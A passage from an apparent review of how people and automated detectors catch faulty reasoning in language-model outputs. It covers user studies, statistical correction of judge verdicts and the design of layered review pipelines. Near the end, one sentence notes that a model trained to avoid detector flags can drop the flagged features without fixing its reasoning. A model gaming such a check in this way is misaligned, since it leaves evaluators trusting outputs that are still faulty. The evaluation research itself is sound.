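| Rewritten with a vivid mental image | 0.505 |
| Rewritten with loaded words | 0.473 |
| Rewritten with a personal story | 0.468 |

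The average relative decrease was 14.5%. Results for individual combinations of model and strategy ranged from 0.533 to a low of 0.380, for loaded words chosen by Qwen3-32B.

Readers had difficulty mainly in naming the fallacy. They labelled about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the rewritten ones as fallacious in some way. However, every original argument contained a fallacy, so the study doesn't measure how often readers mistake sound arguments for fallacious ones.

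The rewriting may also have changed some of the fallacies. In a preliminary test with a wider range of models, annotators judged that the rewriting had preserved the faulty reasoning in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then kept the models and strategies that did best, so the problem was probably smaller in the main study. Still, some answers that they counted as mistakes may have been right.

Readers also reported which emotion they felt most strongly. Their F1 was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, 0.337 for sadness and 0.283 for fear. Fear may make people reason worse, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who misses the fallacy in an alarming argument has more reason to be afraid.

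### Whether reading the reasoning helps

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge an answer better when they see the reasoning behind it, as evaluators often assume. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

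There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some kind of explanation. The shares of wrong answers rejected are calculated from the published accuracy and recall:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 45% | 60.4% |
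| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answers, and rejected about as many wrong ones. Their accuracy was therefore higher, and it matched that of the group with two-sided arguments. The answer-only group also had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, 47.3%.

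None of these differences is reliable, because with about 200 judgements per group, a 6.6-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The more robust finding is that every group's accuracy was close to chance. People who lacked the knowledge to check an argument gained little from reading it, even with money at stake. Participants judged only the answers and were not asked whether the reasoning was sound.

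*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger benefit on a different task. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But the volunteers were using the explanations to answer the questions, not checking them for faults. Explanations that are usually right will help people answer questions even if they rarely notice the wrong ones.

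### How the format matters

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of writing out reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in each format and planted a false calculation or premise in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, then tried to identify the faulty step:

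| Format | Faulty step located | False-alarm rate | Favourite overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Reasoning chosen by majority vote among samples | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

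Participants did best with plain reasoning, although slightly more of them preferred solutions that began with a plan. They most often named ordered subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, but that format had the highest false-alarm rate. Reviewers' opinions about what helps them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their performance.

People located nearly all the faulty steps in the plain format, so these results don't show that reasoning text is useless to reviewers. But the study can't show how much the reasoning helped them, because planting a faulty step requires a text with steps, and the direct answers were barely suitable. Many of the differences are also uncertain. For example, the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. Lim and colleagues planted no missing steps, so the 95.5% applies only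 to errors that a reader can point to.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, seem at first to contradict this preference for plain text. They tested 125 undergraduates on school mathematics problems with planted errors, shown either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays. All three displays put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key figures and gave each quantity its own colour. Two also showed one step at a time.

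| Display | Judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The judgement scores are less impressive than they look because each student saw nine faulty solutions and only one sound one. A student who called every solution faulty would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The study also has too few sound solutions to give useful false-alarm rates. Locating the faulty step is a better test because calling every solution faulty doesn't help, and students with the displays did clearly better at it. The differences in time were too small to distinguish from chance.

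Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-5 wrote different solutions, while Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. Together, the studies suggest prompting the model for plain reasoning and then displaying it so that each step is easy to compare with the question. Neither study tested that combination on harder material, such as long proofs.

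### Lay readers and experts

An obvious objection is that the participants were not real reviewers. They had little training, brief instructions and little reason to care. Chen and colleagues paid €360 for 3,000 sets of ratings, or 12 cents each. Park and colleagues say that their question measures what readers notice spontaneously, not what they would find in an exhaustive review.

The reply has some merit. The students in the interactive-display study spent about a minute on each solution, while the expert annotators for *Hard2Verify* took about two and a half hours. The experts' problems were much harder, but skimming a text for a minute is still a different task from reconstructing every step. Experts can also be quite consistent when they judge a complete argument under clear rules, as the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* were.

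Experts still miss omissions, though. Of the *Hard2Verify* solutions in which experts had passed every step, 12% turned out to have a false step or a gap, even though the experts had taken more care than is practical in almost any evaluation. Experts also agree less about where or why an argument fails than about whether the answer is right, as the earlier disagreements over physics solutions and causes of failure showed.

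None of the planted-fault studies in this section included an expert comparison group. They are good evidence about students, customers and others who read a model's reasoning without special preparation, but weaker evidence about experts such as a mathematician paid to referee a proof. The mathematician probably catches more faults but may still need a reminder to look for what is missing.

### People working with a model critic

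A person and a model can make up for each other's weaknesses only if they miss different faults. Park and colleagues' results are not encouraging for omissions. Suppose a text is rejected if either a crowdworker or a model with generic instructions reports an error, and the two make mistakes independently. Together they would catch 58% of the omissions, compared with 39% for the crowdworker alone, but they would also reject 32% of the sound texts.

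A model with a list of fault types did better alone, with 79% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. The pair would probably also do worse than the calculation suggests, because a gap that one reader finds too obvious to mention is likely to seem so to another. An evaluator should improve the instructions before adding an untrained reviewer to a model check.

It might work better for the model to list possible gaps and a person to decide whether each one matters. A specific objection, such as "The text never shows that the second discount applies to £60", is easier to assess than a general question about errors. The model could use the instructions that found 90% of the omissions, because the person would filter out the many false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the person might simply accept the model's objections, much as people accept confident explanations.

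Palod and colleagues provide a limited test of help from a critic, since one group in their study saw arguments both for and against an answer. That group rejected 53% of wrong answers, the most of any group, compared with 42% for people who saw only an argument in favour. The researchers also report that two-sided arguments helped most when participants weren't confident they could solve the problem, while reasoning text or a summary seemed to help most when they were familiar with it. Those subgroups must have been small, but the pattern is plausible, because people who know the subject can check the steps, while others may at least learn which objections to consider.

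### Conditions for a better review

The evidence favours several changes to how people review reasoning, but only some have had a direct test:

| Condition | Tested on people in these studies? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show steps beside the question, with quantities highlighted | Yes | Students located 79% to 85% of faulty steps, up from 66% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Give arguments against the answer as well as for it | Yes | More wrong answers rejected, but the difference could be chance (Palod and colleagues) |
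| Supply sources | Yes, for judging answers | Less reliance on wrong answers, in earlier work that Palod and colleagues cite |
| List the possible faults, including missing steps | Only on models | Omissions found rose from 31% to 79% (Park and colleagues) |
| Ask for the faulty step | Used, but not compared with a group that wasn't asked | Shows whether a correct verdict had the right basis |
| Hide the final answer | No | The verdict strongly affected how often people reported errors (Park and colleagues) |
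| Use two independent readers | No | Calculation only |

Sources help only if reviewers open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to trust outputs with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once someone checked the references and found them inaccurate. Reviewers should therefore have to identify the passage that supports a claim, because a citation alone may make an unverifiable claim look verified.

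A form that asks reviewers for the number of the faulty step needs a small change to cover omissions, because a missing step has no number. It could let reviewers mark a gap between two steps and write what belongs there. This would also let them request the missing step, which participants in these studies couldn't do. Lim and colleagues note that their participants saw finished outputs and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

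Hiding the answer would stop reviewers from approving an argument just because they like its conclusion. This is easier when the answer comes at the end than when it appears throughout the reasoning. Reviewers would still need to see the answer afterwards to check that it follows from the steps.

A second reader can raise recall or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for combining verdicts. Based on Park and colleagues' figures for omissions, and assuming that both readers have the same vague instructions and make independent mistakes, rejecting a text when either reader objects would raise recall from 39% to 63% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 29%. More than a third of omissions would still go undetected. Requiring both readers to object would reduce the false-alarm rate to 2% but recall to 16%.

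## What a limited detector means for an evaluation pipeline

Surface-feature detectors, step-level checks and human reviewers all miss some faults, so evaluators may want to combine them. The basic case for adding costlier checks to a surface-feature detector has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Surface-feature detectors have a ceiling.
2. At that level, too many faults get through.
3. Costlier checks catch some of the faults that get through.
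4. An evaluation pipeline therefore needs costlier checks.

### Testing the argument

A detector's performance has a ceiling for any fixed set of features, labels and writers, although nobody knows exactly where it is. The ceiling matters less to the argument than it seems to, because an evaluator has to deal with the mistakes of the detector in use, even if someone could build a better one.

Whether too many faults get through depends on how common they are and how much harm they do. The invented detector from the discussion of F1 flags 85% of faulty outputs and 25% of sound ones. If half of all outputs are faulty, 16.7% of the outputs it doesn't flag are faulty. That share falls to 2.2% if a tenth of outputs are faulty, and to 0.4% if only 2% are. A teacher might accept a 2% fault rate in practice problems that the class will discuss together, but a hospital wouldn't accept it in drug doses.

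A more intensive check can catch the faults a detector misses only if someone runs it on the outputs that contain them. In ordinary triage, evaluators run it only on the outputs the detector has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed faults. Even if they ran it on every output, it might not catch those faults, because faults that one method misses can be hard for another to detect.

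The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that catching the extra faults is worth the resources the checks require. Whether that is true depends on what the detector is used for. An evaluator might use it to choose outputs for review, to estimate how often a model's reasoning is faulty, or to compare models.

### Choosing outputs for review

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and a reviewer examines every output a detector flags. The table compares the invented detector with one that flags every output containing a hedge. The hedge detector has a recall of 0.247 and a false-alarm rate of 0.111, the rates Sadi and colleagues found for short factual answers.

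| | Invented detector | Hedge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 3,100 | 1,246 |
| Faulty outputs among those flagged | 850 | 247 |
| Faulty outputs expected in a random sample of the same size | 310 | 125 |
| Faulty outputs left unflagged | 150 of 6,900 (2.2%) | 753 of 8,754 (8.6%) |

A reviewer finds faults in about 28% of the outputs flagged by the invented detector and 20% of those flagged by the hedge detector, compared with about 10% of outputs chosen at random. With random review, about 10% of the unread outputs are also faulty, however many the reviewer reads. Hedges are therefore a reasonable way to choose which outputs to read first. But a reviewer who skips the unflagged outputs misses three-quarters of the faults, and those outputs are almost as likely to be faulty as the original collection.

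Ahtisham and colleagues propose automatically accepting classroom labels that are not flagged. On the likelier reading of their results, about 19% of those labels would still be wrong, compared with 46% before filtering. The researchers warn that wrong labels can bias later analyses.

Triage saves much more money when a person does the costlier check. In the benchmark from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), fact-checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50. Responses contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole response would cost about $85. Reviewing all 10,000 outputs would cost about $850,000, while reviewing only the 3,100 flagged by the invented detector would cost about $263,000. The evaluator would save roughly $3,900 for every fault left unflagged.

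Automatic checks are so cheap that running them on every output can be better than checking only the flagged ones. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 judged proofs for about $0.40 each. At that price, checking only the flagged outputs would save $2,760, or about $18 for each fault left unflagged. Unless a missed fault does very little harm, it would be better to check everything, at least if people don't then have to review all the outputs the check rejects. Longer outputs would cost more to check, but a surface-feature detector mainly saves people's time rather than the cost of running a model.

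These calculations assume that the detector's recall is for faulty reasoning, but most published recall figures are for wrong answers. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 faulty outputs have wrong answers and 400 have right ones. If the invented detector's recall is 0.85 on the outputs with wrong answers but only 0.25 on those with right answers, the same as its false-alarm rate, it would miss 390 faulty outputs instead of 150, and 5.5% of the unflagged outputs would be faulty. An evaluator who tested the detector with answer labels could not discover the extra misses.

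### Estimating how often reasoning is faulty

An evaluator who only wants a model's overall fault rate doesn't need to find every faulty output. However, the flag rate is a bad estimate of the fault rate. The invented detector flags 31% of outputs when only 10% are faulty. For prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

Flag rate = pr + (1 − p)f = f + p(r − f)

Solving for p gives a corrected estimate:

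p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The formula gives (0.31 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25) = 0.10 for the invented detector and (0.1246 − 0.111)/(0.247 − 0.111) = 0.10 for the hedge detector. It works for weak detectors as long as recall is higher than the false-alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

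The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by r − f multiplies the variance of the flag rate by 1/(r − f)², which is about 2.8 for the invented detector and 54 for the hedge detector. With 10,000 outputs, the corrected fault rate has a 95% margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points for the invented detector and ±4.8 for the hedge detector. With 1,000 outputs, the hedge detector's corrected fault rate would be negative about one time in ten.

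Even these margins are optimistic, because they assume that the evaluator knows the detector's recall and false-alarm rate exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate them from outputs with expert labels. If F is the flag rate among n outputs, and the experts labelled m₁ faulty and m₀ sound outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[F(1 − F)/n + p²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

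Suppose experts label 400 random outputs and find 40 faulty ones. Running the invented detector on another 10,000 outputs and correcting for its errors gives an estimate of the fault rate with a margin of error of ±7.1 points. Counting the faults among the 400 gives a margin of ±2.9 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the detector. Running it on more outputs would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimated false-alarm rate.

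Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's verdicts is better than using the human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and can assess an unlimited number of them, it must be at least 85% accurate for there to be any fault rate at which the correction helps. At a fault rate of 10%, the judge needs to be about 93% accurate by their formula. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition for the correction to help. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

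### How many human labels a detector can save

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data such as galaxy images and protein measurements, and it requires no assumptions about how the predictions were made. The evaluator computes the flag rate in a large set of outputs, then uses a random labelled sample to correct the detector's average error:

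Estimate = flag rate in the large set + (fault rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the detector flags 31% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 400, it flags 32.75%, while experts find faults in 12%. Subtracting the 20.75-point difference from 31% gives an estimated fault rate of 10.25%. This is lower than the experts' 12% because the detector flagged slightly more of the sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of faulty outputs.

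Most of this detector's flags are false alarms, though, so the extra flags in the sample are only weak evidence of extra faults. If predictions are poor, the method can do worse than the labels alone, as *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) points out. PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the flags a weight, λ:

Estimate = fault rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the sample)

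Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 leaves the detector out of the estimate. The best λ for the invented detector is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 11.6%.

These are the 95% margins for all four methods, in percentage points, if the true fault rate is 10%:

| Method, with 400 labels and 10,000 further outputs | Invented detector | Hedge detector |
|---|---|---|
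| Labels alone | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| Correction formula | ±7.1 | ±24.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 | ±4.1 |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 | ±2.9 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than the correction formula. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

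Lee and colleagues defend the correction formula because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays accurate when the labelled sample has a different fault rate from the large set, provided recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both. This could matter if an evaluator wants to reuse old labels for a new batch. But recall often changes with the writer or the subject, so labelling a fresh random sample is safer than using either method with old labels.

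PPI++ barely improves on labels alone in this example because the flags are only weakly related to the faults. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, where ρ is the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the true labels. For the invented detector, ρ² is 0.15, so 400 labels are worth at most about 471. For the hedge detector, ρ² is 0.015, so they are worth at most about 406.

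Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it assesses.

The upper limit on agreement means that at least half of a fault detector's flags are false alarms. Suppose 90% of outputs are sound and the detector agrees with experts at most 90% of the time. Its misses and false alarms together are then at least as numerous as the faulty outputs. Every faulty output is either missed or caught, so there must be at least as many false alarms as caught faults. The invented detector has a precision of 27% and the hedge detector 20%, both below the 50% maximum.

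The result also assumes that the evaluator chooses outputs for labelling at random and that the verdicts are yes or no, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit on prediction-powered inference for judges that give graded scores. The result doesn't apply to a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. A very accurate step-level check could therefore save many more labels than a surface-feature detector, especially where checking an argument is easier than producing one.

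In experiments with 2024 models, the possible saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Both judges and the models they evaluate have since improved, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

Agreement with experts is a poor guide to how many labels a detector will save. The hedge detector agrees with them on 82% of outputs and the invented detector on 76%, because most outputs are sound and the hedge detector flags fewer of them. A detector that flagged nothing would agree with the experts 90% of the time and save no labels.

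### Comparing models

Ranking models by flag rate gives the right order if the detector has the same error rates on every model, but it can fail if the error rates differ. Suppose 10% of outputs from each of two models are faulty, and the detector's false-alarm rate is 0.25 on both, but its recall is 0.85 on model A and 0.60 on model B. It would flag 31.0% of A's outputs and 28.5% of B's. With 10,000 outputs from each model, that difference would be highly statistically significant, even though the models produce faulty outputs at the same rate.

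Differences in the false-alarm rate have a larger effect when most outputs are sound. If recall were 0.85 on both models but the false-alarm rate were 0.30 on B, the detector would flag 35.5% of B's outputs. A model that habitually writes "perhaps" could look much worse than its rival only because it triggers more false alarms. This could happen in practice, since the classroom detector did much better on some models' explanations than on others'.

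Correcting both flag rates with the recall and false-alarm rate measured on A increases the false difference between A and B from 2.5 points to 4.2 points. B's estimated fault rate becomes (0.285 − 0.25)/0.60, or 5.8%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. Two language models judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but most of the estimates favoured Qwen:

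| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The confidence intervals in the first two rows excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident of the wrong winner. Using separate error rates avoided this but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ ranked the right model first but greatly overestimated its lead. The judges had trouble telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate was only 0.09 to 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 on Qwen's.

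Fiedler recommends reporting this gap for each model, with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim if the gap is small or differs between models. A detector can pass this check and still distort a comparison between models. On mathematics questions, the gap didn't clearly differ between the two models, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the uncorrected verdicts put Qwen ahead by about 4 points.

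High agreement with experts doesn't solve the problem either. If a judge agrees with the true labels 95% of the time, its score for each model can still be up to 5 points too high or too low. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, reliably ranking two models that differ by 2 points would require more than 99% agreement on both.

For updates to a single model, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes labeling only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, since the other cases can't contribute to the difference between them. This is a sensible way to compare final answers, but it works less well for reasoning, because the two versions can reach the same answer, one by a sound argument and the other by a faulty one.

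A surface-feature detector is also a poor training target. A model rewarded for avoiding flags can learn to drop the features that trigger them without fixing its reasoning, which makes those features less reliable signs of errors.

### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator uses the invented detector to choose outputs for a step-level check, and people review whatever that check rejects. Assume that the check catches 80% of the faulty outputs it sees and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, and that the reviewers, who are experts, catch 90% and wrongly reject 5%. These figures are invented too, but they are plausible for a good checker and careful reviewers. With 1,000 faults among 10,000 outputs, the results are:

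| Stage | Outputs examined | Outputs flagged or rejected | Faulty outputs among these | Faulty outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-feature detector | 10,000 | 3,100 | 850 | 150 |
| Step-level check | 3,100 | 905 | 680 | 170 |
| Human review | 905 | 623 | 612 | 68 |

People read only 905 outputs, and the pipeline rejects only 11 sound ones. But it releases 388 faulty outputs, many more than the 150 that the detector missed. The pipeline rejects only outputs that fail every stage, so overall recall is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.61. Adding checks in this way reduces false alarms but cannot raise recall.

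To catch more faults, the evaluator could run the step-level check on every output. If the check still caught 80% of the faults, 800 faulty outputs and 900 sound ones would go to the reviewers. They would catch 720 faults instead of 612, but would have to read 1,700 outputs instead of 905.

The benefit would be smaller if the check tended to miss the same faults as the detector. The check's 80% recall is an average, and the 150 faulty outputs that the detector missed may be harder to catch than most. The check would find 120 of them at 80% recall, but only 30 at 20%. Either way, it would wrongly reject about 675 of the 6,750 sound outputs that the detector hadn't flagged, so the lower recall would give people almost as much extra work for a quarter of the benefit. An evaluator deciding whether to add a stage therefore needs to know that stage's recall on the faults that the other stages miss.

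None of the studies discussed so far measures how often surface-feature detectors and step-level checks miss the same errors, but there is reason to expect some overlap. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which a more accurate classifier was usually right wherever a less accurate one was, so adding the weaker one would help little. Missing steps are also likely to cause overlap, because every stage can easily overlook them.

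The stages will be more useful together if they look for different things. For example, a model other than the one that wrote the output could look for missing steps without seeing the reference answer, while reviewers concentrate on the possible gaps it flags and on claims that need outside sources.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they couldn't decide. In the fact-checking benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, annotators couldn't settle 29.2% of the claims, even though nearly all the claims came with web pages that might have contained the evidence. If reviewers must choose between "sound" and "faulty", they will label many unverifiable claims "sound". Reviewers should start with the claims that directly answer the question, because mistakes in those claims do more damage. All six language models in the study were also less accurate at checking them than at checking supplementary details.

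Finally, the evaluator should have experts audit a random sample of the outputs that the detector didn't flag, because nothing else in this design would reveal a fall in the detector's recall. If experts examine 400 of the 6,900 unflagged outputs and find nine faulty ones, the estimated fault rate is 2.25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 4.2%, or between 80 and 290 faults among all the unflagged outputs. If they find none, there could still be about 50.

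The audit should also cover the 2,195 outputs that the detector flagged and the step-level check then cleared. In this example, 170 of them (7.7%) are faulty, more than three times the rate among the unflagged outputs. A sample of 200 should contain about 15 faulty outputs.

A model can select suspicious outputs for the sample more often than others, as long as every output has a known minimum chance of selection and the selection is made before anyone sees the expert's label. Each fault is then weighted by the inverse of its output's chance of selection, so a fault found in an output with a 2% chance counts as 50 faults. *Pay Only for Disagreement* uses the same two safeguards and shows that, with them, a biased or outdated judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the result. Auditing only the suspicious outputs removes this protection, because faults in ordinary-looking outputs would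 never appear in the sample.
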